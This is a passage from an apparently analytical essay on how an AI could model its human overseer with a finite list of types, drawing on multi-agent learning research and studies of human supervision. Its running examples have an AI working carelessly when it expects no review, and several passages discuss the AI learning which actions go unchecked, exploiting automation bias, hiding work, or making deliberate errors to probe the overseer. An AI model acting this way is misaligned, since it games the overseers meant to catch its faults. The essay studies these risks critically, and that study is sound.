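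A Berk-Nash equilibrium differs from the subjective equilibrium described for interactive POMDPs, in which an agent can be wrong only about things that never happen. Here the AI is wrong about something it sees in every round. It expects reviews 20% of the time and observes them 45% of the time, but no type on its list fits better.

The AI's behaviour doesn't always settle, however. If the overseer reviews 60% of quick submissions instead of 45%, quick work produces evidence for the 0.8 type and careful work produces evidence for the 0.2 type, so the AI keeps switching between quick and careful work. In the long run it works quickly in 80% of rounds and averages 1.36 per round, even less than before. Adding more fixed rates to the list would improve its forecasts, but no fixed rate can represent the fact that she reviews less when the AI works carefully.

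### Errors that prevent the AI from finishing

Some wrong lists do no harm. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy illustrate this with a player who alternates between two actions, L and R, starting with L. HBA completes its task as soon as it chooses the same action as the other player in a round. Its list contains a type that always plays R and a type that repeats L, R, R. Each type is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict R in the second round, so HBA completes the task in that round at the latest, whatever its posterior.

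Now suppose the list contains only a type that plays R, L, R, L. HBA always chooses the action it expects the other player to take, but the other player always does the opposite, so HBA never finishes. Bayes' rule can't correct this because the list has no other type. The type's posterior would stay at one even if it gave unexpected actions a small probability. An AI has the same problem if it needs its overseer's approval but sends requests only in the hours when it wrongly expects her to be at her desk.

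Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call a list like this *critical*. A list is critical if there is a set of unfinished states that meets three conditions. First, in each state, the AI has an action that could lead to completion, both in reality and by its own estimate. Second, the AI has some chance of entering the set. Third, once inside, it never leaves. The AI keeps acting there, expecting each time that its chosen action will work.

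To find out when a wrong list is good enough, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compare two versions of HBA. The informed version is always given the other agents' current and future types, while the ordinary version uses its list and posterior. Both get a payoff of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy describe four guarantees, each stronger than the last, of how closely the ordinary version matches the informed one.

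| If the informed version | Then the ordinary version | This holds if |
|---|---|---|
| might finish | might finish | the list is uncritical, and the ordinary version takes only actions that really could lead to completion |
| is certain to finish | is certain to finish | the list is uncritical, and the ordinary version enters only states that the informed version could also have entered |
| finishes with at least probability $p$ | finishes with at least probability $p$ | the list is uncritical, and the ordinary version takes only actions that the informed version might have taken |
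| finishes within $t$ steps with at least probability $p$ | does the same for the same $t$ and $p$ | there is a probabilistic bisimulation between the two |

The third guarantee is exact only if HBA doesn't discount later payoffs. With discounting, HBA may choose a faster route over a more reliable one, so the two versions' chances of finishing can differ, but only within certain limits.

A *probabilistic bisimulation* sorts the states into groups so that no group contains both completed and unfinished states. Whenever the two versions are in the same group, even in different states, they must have the same probability of moving to each group next. Both versions start in the same state, so at every step they have the same probability of being in each group, and therefore of having finished. They can still take different actions and pass through different states. For example, if an AI works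 carefully whether it believes that the overseer reviews 60% of submissions or 90%, mistaking one rate for the other doesn't affect its progress.

Efficient software can check this condition, but the check has to include the true types, and a designer who knew those could simply put them on the list. In practice, a designer would use the check to test a list in advance against a range of overseers the AI might meet. If an overseer remembers everything, the states also have to include everything she remembers, which can make the number of states very large. The four guarantees cover only whether and when the AI finishes, so an AI could meet all of them and still get poor payoffs along the way, or leave its overseer much less willing to trust it.

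### Testing a hypothesis during the interaction

An AI that doesn't know the true type can still ask whether the overseer's record looks like something its model would produce. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, turn this question into a statistical test:

1. Combine the types into one hypothesis by averaging their predictions, weighted by the posterior. The test also works for a single type.
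2. After every round, add the overseer's real action to one record. To another record, add an action drawn at random from the hypothesis's prediction for that round.
3. Score both records for how well they fit the hypothesis, and calculate the average difference between the scores.
4. Generate more simulated records, usually 50, and compare each with the one from step 2. This shows how large the difference can be by chance if the hypothesis is true.
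5. Fit a skew-normal curve, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to these simulated differences. The p-value is approximately the height of the curve at the observed difference divided by its height at the peak.
6. Reject the hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.01.

In symbols, the average difference after $t$ rounds is

$$T=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[z_k(a^\tau)-z_k(\hat a^\tau)\big],$$

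where $a^\tau$ is the overseer's record up to round $\tau$, $\hat a^\tau$ is the simulated one, and $z_1,\dots,z_K$ are the scores. The experiments used three scores. One divides the probability of the observed action by the probability of the likeliest action and averages the result over rounds. Another compares the probability of the observed action with the probabilities of actions that the hypothesis would generate. The last measures how far the frequencies of the observed actions overlap with the predicted frequencies.

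The earlier example shows why this test can work where the posterior fails. Suppose the AI is nearly certain that the overseer reviews 20% of submissions, but she really reviews half. The score that uses the likeliest action counts each acceptance as 1 and each review as 0.25. An overseer who reviewed 20% would average 0.85 in the long run, and her average over 100 rounds would rarely differ from that by more than 0.06. The real overseer averages about 0.63. The test compares her with what the type predicts, so it doesn't matter that the only other type on the list fits no better.

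Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 rounds each, and the hypothesis was true in half of them. The agents chose among 2, 10 or 20 actions with probabilities that changed at random from round to round, regardless of what anyone did. The test's accuracy, the share of rounds in which it gave the right verdict, was often close to 100%. But accuracy was very poor when the test used only the frequency score and the hypothesis was false, because in the long run all such agents take each action about equally often. Using 50 simulated records instead of 10 raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and going from 50 to 100 added almost nothing. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds.

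An accuracy close to 100% may not be enough for an AI that changes its plan as soon as the test rejects its model. A test that accepts a true model 99% of the time will still wrongly reject it in about 100 rounds out of 10,000. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy recommend combining the p-value with other evidence, and suggest switching to a new list of types or a default plan only if the test keeps rejecting the model.

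### An agent that changes only when the modeller does

The test did less well with agents that adapt to what the other player has done. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy repeated it with such agents on the 78 two-player games from the study of priors. It was still generally good at accepting true hypotheses, but its results on false ones were mixed. The test uses only the evidence that the modeller's own behaviour produces. If the hypothesis and the true behaviour differ only after actions that the modeller never takes, the test cannot distinguish them, whatever score it uses.

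When the modeller acted at random, it saw more of the other agent's behaviour, and accuracy rose significantly. The gain was largest for agents controlled by decision trees. Accuracy stayed relatively low for agents controlled by neural networks, partly because two different networks can choose each action with almost the same probability.

Types F and H, for example, differ only after the overseer finds an error. As long as the AI makes no errors, the test will accept F whether the overseer is F or H, so the AI gets no warning from it before the change.

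It may also be slow to detect the change afterwards. Suppose the overseer is H and finds her first error after 1,000 clean rounds, so her review rate rises from 20% to 80%. Her new behaviour averages 0.4 instead of 0.85 on the score that uses the most likely action, but the average over her whole record takes more than 50 further rounds to leave the normal range. The full test is slower still, because $T$ also averages over every earlier stage of the record. A test that used only the last 20 rounds would detect the change after about eight, though it would be worse at finding small, lasting differences. If H had been on the list, two reviews after the error would have raised the odds in her favour to 16 to 1.

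Acting at random would reveal more about a human overseer too, but the AI would have to make errors on purpose, and she might not forgive them. Some of her behaviour also depends on things the AI cannot see, such as an instruction from her manager. The test assumes that the modeller's own observations determine the other agent's action probabilities, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy leave other cases to future work.

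### Detecting an opponent in disguise

A more sophisticated agent may deliberately imitate a type on the modeller's list. *ℵ-IPOMDP*, by Alon and colleagues, studies this in a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver's list has three types of sender: one that makes random offers and two that want to keep as much as possible but have different limits on what they will give away. The real sender isn't on the list because it reasons one level deeper than the receiver, which also lets it simulate how the receiver's beliefs will change.

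The sender begins with a fairly generous offer, which a selfish sender on the list would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. A receiver can't influence a random sender, so its best response is to accept every offer. The sender then makes much lower offers. These don't weaken the receiver's belief, because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer. Depending on its own limit, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

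Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two extra checks for each type on its list. The first uses gzip, a common file-compression program, to compare the pattern of offers with simulated offers from that type. It flags offers that compress unusually well, as a long run of identical low offers does. The second compares the receiver's total earnings with the range it would expect from that type. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no types remain, the receiver refuses every offer.

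The sender knew about the checks and still pretended to be random, but it now had to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible amount. With one combination of settings, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. In a zero-sum game, where the fallback was to choose the action with the best worst case, a deeper opponent's gain fell from 2 per round to zero.

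The results depended heavily on how strict the checks were. Strict checks often flagged senders who really were random, so the receiver refused offers it should have accepted. Some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half against the deceptive sender with the lower limit, because the game broke down. No combination of settings was best against every sender. Alon and colleagues assume that any mismatch comes from an opponent that reasons more deeply, but they acknowledge that an innocent error in the model could trigger the same response.

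These checks would also classify an overseer as abnormal if she audited the AI in unexpected ways, even though she isn't exploiting anyone. If the AI stopped cooperating whenever it failed to predict her, it would be punishing her for doing her job. Alon and colleagues suggest using such checks to protect people instead, by comparing a language model's output with the output expected in that context and flagging possible manipulation.

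### What the AI can do about a bad list

One remedy is to add a type that learns. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy point out that if a learned model on the list is guaranteed to find the true behaviour, the list will eventually become uncritical. In the earlier example of an overseer who reviews half of all submissions, we can add a type that estimates her rate as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ reviews in $n$ rounds. With equal priors, this type has a posterior of 0.92 if she reviews 10 of the first 20 submissions. If she reviews 50 of the first 100, the odds in its favour are hundreds of millions to one. Epistemic Social Learning goes further and keeps adjusting every type on its list.

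But a learned type can capture only the patterns that its form allows. A simple count of reviews, for example, would not reveal that the overseer reviews 45% of quick work and 10% of careful work, because it ignores what the AI did. An AI that relied on this count would work quickly whenever the share of rounds reviewed was below one third and carefully whenever it was above. It would work quickly two thirds of the time and average 1.77 per round instead of 2. Separate counts for quick and careful work would fix this, but no count can show how she reacts to something that has never happened.

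Søndberg-Jeppesen and colleagues add a random type as a catch-all. It needs no data, and a rise in its posterior suggests that something is missing from the list. The bargaining game shows the danger of treating it as a real description of the other agent. A random overseer doesn't react to anything, so an AI that took this type literally would plan as if its work had no effect on her.

It is safer to treat a high posterior for the random type, or a failed test, as a signal to stop relying on the list. The AI then needs a fallback, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy mention a *maximin* strategy, which maximises the payoff the AI can guarantee itself whatever the other agent does. With the usual payoffs, this means careful work, which always earns 2 and gives up at most 1 per round, when the overseer would have accepted everything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the maximin strategy is always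 to defect, which guarantees 1 but gives up the 3 that each player could get if both cooperated. Whether maximin suits an overseer therefore depends on the payoffs the designer chose. If reviews lowered the AI's payoff and it could avoid them by hiding its work, the maximin strategy might be to hide it.

The AI could also ask her. Suppose her answer to "Would you review more often after finding an error?" matches her real behaviour 90% of the time. A yes would move the odds between H and F from even to 9 to 1, even if the AI had made no errors. Watching her could not provide this evidence until the AI made one. If the AI asks an open question, she may describe a rule that nobody had listed, such as checking everything that affects payments.

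Her answer is still only evidence, because she may not know how she would react and has good reason to keep the timing of her spot checks to herself. She also learns something about the AI from the question, since a system that asks what happens after an error may be planning to make one. She might start reviewing more often because it asked, and the AI would then need a type that includes her reaction to the question.

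## How people model and adapt to the machines they supervise

The overseers in the examples so far follow invented rules. To list types for a real overseer, a designer needs to know how far that person thinks through the AI's reasoning, how working with the AI changes them, and whether a few simple rules can predict their behavior. Researchers have some evidence on each question, but much of it comes from games that last a few minutes.

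### How deeply people reason about each other

A standard test of depth of reasoning is the *p*-beauty contest. In one version, three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the other two to average 50 should pick about 29, because two thirds of the average of 50, 50 and 29 is about 29. A player who expects the others to pick 29 should pick about 16, and repeating the argument eventually leads to 0, which is a Nash equilibrium. *Level-k* models sort players by how many of these steps they take, and assume that each player expects everyone else to be one step behind. *Cognitive-hierarchy* models let a player expect a mixture of all the lower levels, as an I-POMDP can.

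*The Flatland Fallacy*, a review of limits on human thinking, reports that people can rarely reason more than two steps ahead of others. The limit also appears outside games. In *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2015) tested how well 110 adolescents and young adults could follow nested beliefs of the form "he thinks that she thinks". They did worse at the third, fourth and fifth levels than at the first two, and people with better working memory tended to do better overall.

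*Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* (Xiang, Ray and colleagues, 2012) fitted a nested model much like an I-POMDP to the choices of 195 pairs of people in a trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives \$20 and sends any part of it to a trustee. The amount sent triples, and the trustee decides how much to send back. The model describes each player by a dislike of taking an unfair share and by a depth of thought. Investors at every depth learn how fair the trustee is, so even level 0 is a little more sophisticated than the lowest strategy level of an I-POMDP. A level-1 investor also simulates the choices of a level-0 trustee, and a level-2 investor simulates a level-1 trustee.

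The best fit put 102 investors at level 0, 49 at level 1 and 44 at level 2. The level-0 investors sent little throughout, which tended to end cooperation. The others started with high offers, and those at level 2 cut their offers near the end, when they had less future cooperation to protect. Investors at levels 1 and 2 earned significantly more than those at level 0, but those at level 2 did not earn significantly more than those at level 1.

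These levels describe groups much better than they predict individuals. The model allowed five choices per round, so guessing would give each a probability of 20%. The average likelihood that Xiang and colleagues report means the model typically gave the investor's actual choice a probability of about 30%. They had also fitted each person's parameters to those same ten choices, so the model would probably predict new choices less well. The model also assumed that everybody looks only one round ahead. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* treats the planning horizon as another parameter to estimate, which makes sense because an investor who doesn't plan far ahead can easily look like one who reasons at a low level.

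### Depth depends on the opponent

Xiang and colleagues estimated different depths for healthy investors depending on whether their trustees were healthy or had borderline personality disorder. Earlier work had found that trustees with the disorder couldn't keep an investor's cooperation, so part of an investor's estimated depth may come from how the trustee behaves. An AI therefore may not be able to measure an overseer's depth once and plan around it.

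Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) point out in *Game Theory of Mind* that a player who reasons to a limited depth also has to guess how deeply the opponent reasons. That guess can be wrong, and it can change during play. Researchers who fitted I-POMDPs to human choices found signs of deeper reasoning in simple games where one player's gain is the other's loss than in games with mixed interests. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* reports that many children and adults playing matching pennies, a competitive game, seemed to reason about their opponent, but the choices of many others fitted a simpler rule that only reacts to the previous round. A later study from the same line of work, *Socially smart software agents entice people to use higher order theory of mind*, tested software opponents that themselves reason about the player, with the result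 stated in its title.

People may also expect a machine to reason differently from a person. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the three-player beauty contest for money, first against other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. Against the models, the average number students picked fell from 29 to 23, and the share who picked zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 who picked zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize.

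Practice may explain some of the drop, because every student played the human games first. In the three sessions where students had tried several versions before the comparable human game, the average fell by only 4.1, which was not statistically significant. The evidence that people expect more from machines is therefore suggestive, and it concerns two models from before 2024.

Those expectations were also wrong. ChatGPT and Claude had both picked 50. Any number below 50 wins against two players who pick 50, so a student who expected the models to reason perfectly still won, and would not have learned of the mistake by winning. An overseer can likewise keep a mistaken model of an AI as long as it leads her to decisions that turn out well.

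A small change in an overseer's depth of reasoning can reverse the predicted action. In the one-submission game used to illustrate strategy levels, an overseer at level 2 accepts and one at level 3 reviews. If an overseer usually reasons at level 2 but takes one more step because she thinks the AI is clever, she reviews, whereas a measurement of her play against people would predict that she accepts.

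An AI can try to infer what its overseer expects of it. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) uses a simplified I-POMDP written from the person's point of view. Her hidden state includes a guess about what kind of agent the robot is, and the robot infers that guess from her actions. The robot models she can choose from are rules that map states to actions and don't include a model of her. This keeps the calculation manageable and suits people who don't reason many levels deep, but it can't represent an overseer who wonders what the AI thinks of her.

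### People who adapt to a robot

Many people change their behaviour to suit a machine, and some robots plan for this. Nikolaidis and colleagues introduced a formal model of this adaptation in 2016, using a task in which a person and a robot carry a table together. The study had 69 participants, according to the review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025). The pair can turn the table clockwise or anticlockwise. If they try to turn it in different directions, the person may switch to the robot's direction at the next step. A number $\alpha$, called *adaptability*, measures how inclined the person is to switch. The model assumes that people act on only the last $k$ interactions, because they often lack the time and mental capacity to consider the whole history, according to *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017).

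The robot treats adaptability as the person's type and infers it during the task. For simplicity, suppose $\alpha$ is the chance that the person switches after a disagreement, and the robot considers two types, stubborn ($\alpha = 0.1$) and flexible ($\alpha = 0.7$). If the person twice refuses to switch, the odds move from even to $(0.9/0.3)^2$, or 9 to 1, in favour of the stubborn type. The robot can then give way, whereas with a flexible partner it would do better to insist on the direction that works best.

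*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) compares this method with two simpler ones. A robot that always followed the person's preference performed worse, because many people were willing to adapt and it never gave them a reason to. People rated it about as trustworthy as the robot that used this method. A robot that ignored the person and always pursued the best goal performed best by definition, but people trusted it less. Experiments on carrying objects, moving around people and sharing control of a robot all favoured mutual adaptation over adaptation by the robot alone.

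This is good evidence that a single number can capture something useful about how people adapt. But the person in these tasks usually loses little by giving way, and the robot knows which goal is best. An overseer who gives way whenever the AI insists on its own plan has stopped supervising it, so an AI that tests her adaptability this way would undermine the purpose of having her there. The assumption of limited memory also suits a fast physical task better than a job with written records, where an overseer can look up a fault she has forgotten.

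### People who supervise AI agents

Anthropic studied how people's use of its programming agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. New users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of the study, that share is above 40% among people who have used the agent for at least 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupt it rises from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* also describes less step-by-step approval and more interruption.

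The interruptions suggest that experienced overseers supervise differently, by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. An AI that counted only approvals would conclude that they had become lenient. However, an overseer who watches closely but sees no reason to interrupt leaves the same record as one who has stopped watching. A type with a single review rate doesn't distinguish between them, although they would react very differently to a visible fault.

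These figures may have explanations other than growing trust. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as it appears in The Greek Courier, acknowledges that some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings because they prefer to give the agent more independence. Cautious users may also give up on the product early, which would leave experienced users more trusting on average. Types F and H differ in what a person does after the agent makes a serious error, and an average across sessions doesn't show how any one person responds.

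In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. The third group wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

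The group that wrote rules let through about 60% of the unrequested actions, about 20 percentage points more than the group that judged every action and 14.5 more than the group with automated review. The rules themselves permitted few of these actions. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which feature led people to approve so many of these actions.

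Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. The gap also limits how much an AI could learn by asking an overseer about her policy. Many people who gave strict-sounding rules, such as "ask me before you delete anything", approved actions they had never requested. The agent could learn from their rules when they wanted to decide, but little about what they would decide.

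Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reveal other influences on how people supervise agents at work. Several software practitioners said they skip the reasoning an agent displays because reading it takes too much time or attention. One complained that following it closely turned him from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". Another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. The agent had done nothing to cause that change, and nothing in their shared history would explain it, just as when a manager privately tells an overseer to be stricter.

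An overseer's decision can also depend on how the AI presents its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and *anchoring*, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A type could include both effects only if the AI's history records what the overseer saw and in what order. An AI that learned such a type would also learn how to get bad work approved.

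Her standards may also change. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists "criteria drift", a change in what the user requires, among the reasons to keep a person involved in an agent's work. An I-POMDP can track a loss of trust more easily than a change in her standards, because its update formula holds her preferences constant.

### Testing short lists of types on strangers

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested a finite type set directly on visitors to an exhibition. The visitors were aged 9 to 72, with an average age of about 17. Each played the Prisoner's Dilemma or rock-paper-scissors against HBA and a rival algorithm, in random order and without knowing which was which. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy expected people to switch between several simple behaviours instead of following one complicated rule, so they wrote short lists of types and let HBA's beliefs change quickly.

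The list for rock-paper-scissors had six types. One copies the opponent's last move, and another repeats its own move unless it has just lost. Two avoid the moves they have played recently. The last two predict that the opponent will avoid its own recent moves, and they play whatever beats the predicted move, so the list included types for people with a simple model of HBA. None of the six could represent a visitor who understood that HBA was matching their moves against a list.

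With this list, HBA won more often than the rival algorithm, but its average payoff over the match was not significantly higher. Judging by HBA's posterior, visitors in the Prisoner's Dilemma went through an average of 4.45 types and kept each for about five rounds. After two rounds of mutual cooperation, at least four of the five types on the list predicted that the visitor would cooperate again, so a correct forecast then was little evidence for any particular type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy measured payoffs, wins and cooperation, which can be good even if the forecasts are poor.

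In another part of the study, six people took HBA's role in the larger foraging task, each playing 1,000 games over a week. All six finished every game and collected food more efficiently than a version of HBA that always knew the other players' types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute their efficiency partly to people's much greater ability to plan. A short list of simple habits might describe a person's play in a quick game but not the same person's play in a game that rewards planning far ahead.

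In other tests of partner models, a person and a machine worked towards a shared goal. The table-carrying robots worked better with people when they inferred how adaptable each person was. In the cooking game that Biswas and colleagues used, 25 people did better with a robot trained on level-1 partners than with one trained on fixed partners. The people in these tests had little reason to hide their intentions or to wonder whether the robot was behaving well only because they were watching, but overseers often have reason to do both.

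### From minutes to months

The exhibition games lasted 20 rounds and the trust game ten. An overseer who handles ten submissions a day gets through 20 rounds in two days and over 2,000 in a year. Visitors seemed to switch types every five rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they were trying out ideas in an unfamiliar game. The experiment gives no evidence that an overseer would keep switching at that rate, which would mean changing her approach twice a day all year. A designer who used it to set how quickly an AI forgets would be guessing.

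Experimenters also control how a game ends. In *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), people played against each other or against algorithms for 50 to 57 rounds. The researchers hid the exact number because players behave differently when they know the end is near, as the level-2 investors in the trust game did. Supervision has visible deadlines, and an overseer may accept work the day before a release that she would have sent back a month earlier. An AI that knows about the deadline can include it in its history, but it can't learn how strong these effects are from a study designed to remove them.

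Feedback is also slower at work. An investor learns in the same round how much the trustee has returned, but an overseer may not discover a software fault until months after the code was approved. The overseer might then become stricter about work that has been perfect for weeks. An AI that sees only recent submissions would see no reason for the change.

The machine also changes over months, unlike the algorithms in most of these games. The Decoder suggests that users may let Claude Code work alone for longer because the product has steadily improved, their trust has grown, and their tasks have become more ambitious. Someone with 750 sessions has probably used several versions, and her opinion of the current one is partly based on earlier ones. A new version that starts with an empty record would have to model a person whose reactions depend partly on another system's mistakes.

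The laboratory results support including three candidate types in a designer's model: people who react only to the last round, people who reason one or two steps ahead, and people who give way. The results don't show how common each type is among overseers, because the participants were students and visitors to a science exhibition, who had no responsibility for what the machine did next.

### Teams and written procedures

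The overseer is often a group, such as a company's reviewers, and a written procedure can make the group's behaviour more regular than any one person's. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described setting limits in advance on which directories an agent could touch and which commands it could use. If software enforces such a limit, the AI can predict the response to a forbidden command without modelling anybody's mood or depth of reasoning. Yan's participants could have made themselves equally predictable by choosing "never" or "allow". A rule such as "ask" sends the decision back to a person, so the AI can't tell from the rule alone what the decision will be.

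A procedure can also specify how the overseers learn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that organisations relax approval requirements when agents prove reliable, and that developers use data on the agents' performance to decide when. Suppose a company stops reviewing routine changes after 200 clean reviews and starts again after any fault. An AI that knows this rule can represent it as a single type and predict exactly how reviewing will change, including what would happen after its own first fault, without having to commit one.

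But a team's reviewing can also depend on things the AI can't see. Suppose two reviewers take alternate weeks, and one checks 10% of submissions while the other checks 50%. The manager knows the rota and can predict the change, but to the AI the team looks like one overseer whose strictness changes every Monday. If the AI pools their records, it expects a review 30% of the time, so with the usual payoffs it always works quickly and averages 2.1 per round. If it knew the rota, it would work carefully in the strict reviewer's weeks and average 2.35.

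The company's rule about clean reviews may also count faults by other copies of the AI. A mistake in another department then brings back full reviews for a copy that has made none. The reviewers are following their procedure exactly, but the reviewed copy's history doesn't include the mistake that triggered the full reviews.

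## Whether a finite type set can represent a human overseer

A finite list of types can represent an overseer if five things are true of her:

1. What she does depends only on things the AI can observe.
2. Her rule is on the AI's list.
3. Her rule stays the same.
4. The AI can find out which rule it is at an acceptable cost.
5. The rule still predicts her once the AI acts on it.

If the first three premises hold exactly, the fifth follows, because a type gives a probability for every possible history, including those the AI brings about by using the type. But a designer will usually defend the second premise by arguing that a nearly correct type is enough. The fifth premise then needs its own defence, because the AI's plans may lead to exactly the histories where the type is wrong.

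### What the AI can see of her reasons

Hidden causes often do no harm. If an overseer skips reviews on days full of meetings, and the meetings have nothing to do with the AI's work, the AI needs only the average rate of skipped reviews. A company can also give the AI more to observe, such as the reviewers' rota and the release dates.

The difficult cases are those in which the overseer knows something about the AI and the AI doesn't know that she knows it. A colleague may have told her that another copy of the AI deleted a database, or she may have read the AI's logs. The AI can't treat this knowledge as noise, because it is related to how the AI behaves. Telling the AI everything she knows would make the first premise true, but it would also show the AI which of its actions nobody checks, so a designer may prefer to leave the premise false.

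### An overseer who counts and one who doubts

Take an overseer who estimates the AI's error rate from her own reviews. She starts from a Beta(1, 4) distribution, as though she had already seen one faulty submission and four clean ones. After $n$ reviews that found $k$ faults, her estimate is

$$\hat q = \frac{k+1}{n+5}.$$

The overseer loses 10 units of utility if she misses a fault and 1 if she does a review, so she reviews as long as $10\hat q$ is at least 1. Her estimate of the probability of a fault, $\hat q$, starts at 0.2. After five clean reviews it is 1/10, which is just high enough for her to review once more. After a sixth clean review it is 1/11, and she stops.

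This *counting overseer* is a single type with a very small memory. To predict her, the AI needs to know only how many more clean reviews it will take before she stops reviewing. This number starts at 6, falls by 1 with every clean review and rises by 9 with every review that finds a fault. If she never hears about faults in work she has accepted, she never starts reviewing again.

She is also good evidence that approximate types are enough. Suppose the AI wants to work quickly as soon as she stops reviewing, and wrongly believes that her number starts at 8. It works carefully on two more submissions than it has to, and loses 1 point on each. The opposite mistake is worse. If it believes the number starts at 4, it works quickly on the fifth submission, she finds the fault, and her number goes from 2 to 11. People in experiments rarely reasoned more than a step or two ahead, so rules about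 as simple as hers may describe many real overseers.

Suppose another overseer, with the same costs, asks whether the work she has reviewed is representative of the work she hasn't. She considers two kinds of AI. A *steady* AI has the same error rate on every submission, which she describes with the same Beta(1, 4) distribution. A *selective* AI works carefully when it expects a review and leaves a fault whenever it expects her to accept. She gives the selective AI a probability of only 2%.

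Six clean reviews are certain with a selective AI and have a probability of 0.4 with a steady one. They therefore raise her probability for the selective AI to

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98\times 0.4} \approx 0.049.$$

If she now accepted a submission as the AI expected, the chance of a fault would be about $0.049 + 0.951/11 = 0.135$. Ten times this is more than 1, so she keeps reviewing. However many clean reviews follow, the chance never falls below about 0.129, and it eventually rises. This *sceptical overseer* is therefore never satisfied by the record that satisfies the counting overseer after six submissions.

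It would satisfy her if she had considered a third possibility. If she also gives 30% probability to an AI that never makes errors, and lowers the probability of the steady AI to 68%, she stops after only three clean reviews. So the AI can't work out a stopping point from her costs and the record alone. It also needs to know her own type set, meaning the kinds of AI she has in mind and how likely she thinks each one is.

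The overseer's rule takes a history and returns an action, so a designer who knew her hypotheses could add it to the AI's list of types. But adding it may change how the AI works, and then the selective AI she imagines may no longer resemble the real one. Wyeth and colleagues showed that some sets of strategies contain the best responses to beliefs about the set itself, but their set is infinite and no program can compute it exactly. A designer with a short list can include only some of the possible overseers, for example a few sceptical ones who start with different degrees of suspicion. This is enough if the real overseer's suspicions take a form that the designer thought of.

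### New ideas and expensive lessons

The counting overseer meets the third premise, since her rule stays the same when her estimate changes. Written procedures make the premise even more plausible, because they can outlast the people who apply them.

However, a person can also think of something new. Suppose the counting overseer has just seen her sixth clean review when she reads an article about AI systems that work carefully only when they expect a check. She gives this possibility 2%, looks at her record again and, like the sceptical overseer, decides to go on reviewing. The AI's history is the same before and after she reads the article, but her next action is different. Bayes' rule can't describe the change either, since it never raises a hypothesis's probability from zero. The AI could list an overseer who becomes sceptical at some unknown date, but only if somebody foresaw her new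 idea.

The overseer's standards may also change, and formal models of oversight tend to exclude this. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a game in which the human's preferences are drawn at random before the first round and then stay fixed.

The number of errors the AI must make to learn her rule depends on which part of the rule it needs to know. It can distinguish the counting overseer from the sceptical one without making any errors, because they behave differently after the sixth clean review. For many decisions, it only needs to know whether the chance of a review is above one third.

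Her reaction to a serious error is much harder to learn. As with the person who might retaliate for ever, the AI could observe it only by making the error. A deliberate fault that gets past the counting overseer is as bad for her as ten reviews, and she never agreed to the experiment. The AI can also fail to learn in Tong's game, where only the human's interventions reveal her preferences. As long as she trusts the AI in every round, it learns nothing about what she values. An AI with a spotless record and a trusting overseer may therefore know her less well than one she corrects every week.

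### Acting on the prediction

A type can fail once the AI acts on it, even if the overseer's rule hasn't changed. Suppose that at the end of each year the counting overseer opens ten old submissions, chosen at random from those she accepted. While the AI works carefully, these audits find no faults, so a type that leaves them out predicts her perfectly. The AI then relies on this type and works quickly once she has stopped reviewing. If the next audit finds ten faults, she reviews at least the next 90 submissions, which the type did not predict.

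However, many predictions stay accurate after the AI acts on them. If an AI learns that its overseer takes longer to review changes to payment code when they come without an explanation, it can start explaining them. She then reviews them faster, as predicted, and the prediction gives her no reason to behave differently. Most everyday predictions about an overseer are probably like this. The fifth premise may fail when the AI gains from something she would want to prevent, because she then has a reason to change her rule as soon as she notices.

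There is therefore a good case for using a finite list of types when the overseer follows a known procedure and wants roughly what the AI wants, but the case is weak when she asks why her record looks the way it does, because the list must then include the theories she might form about the AI.

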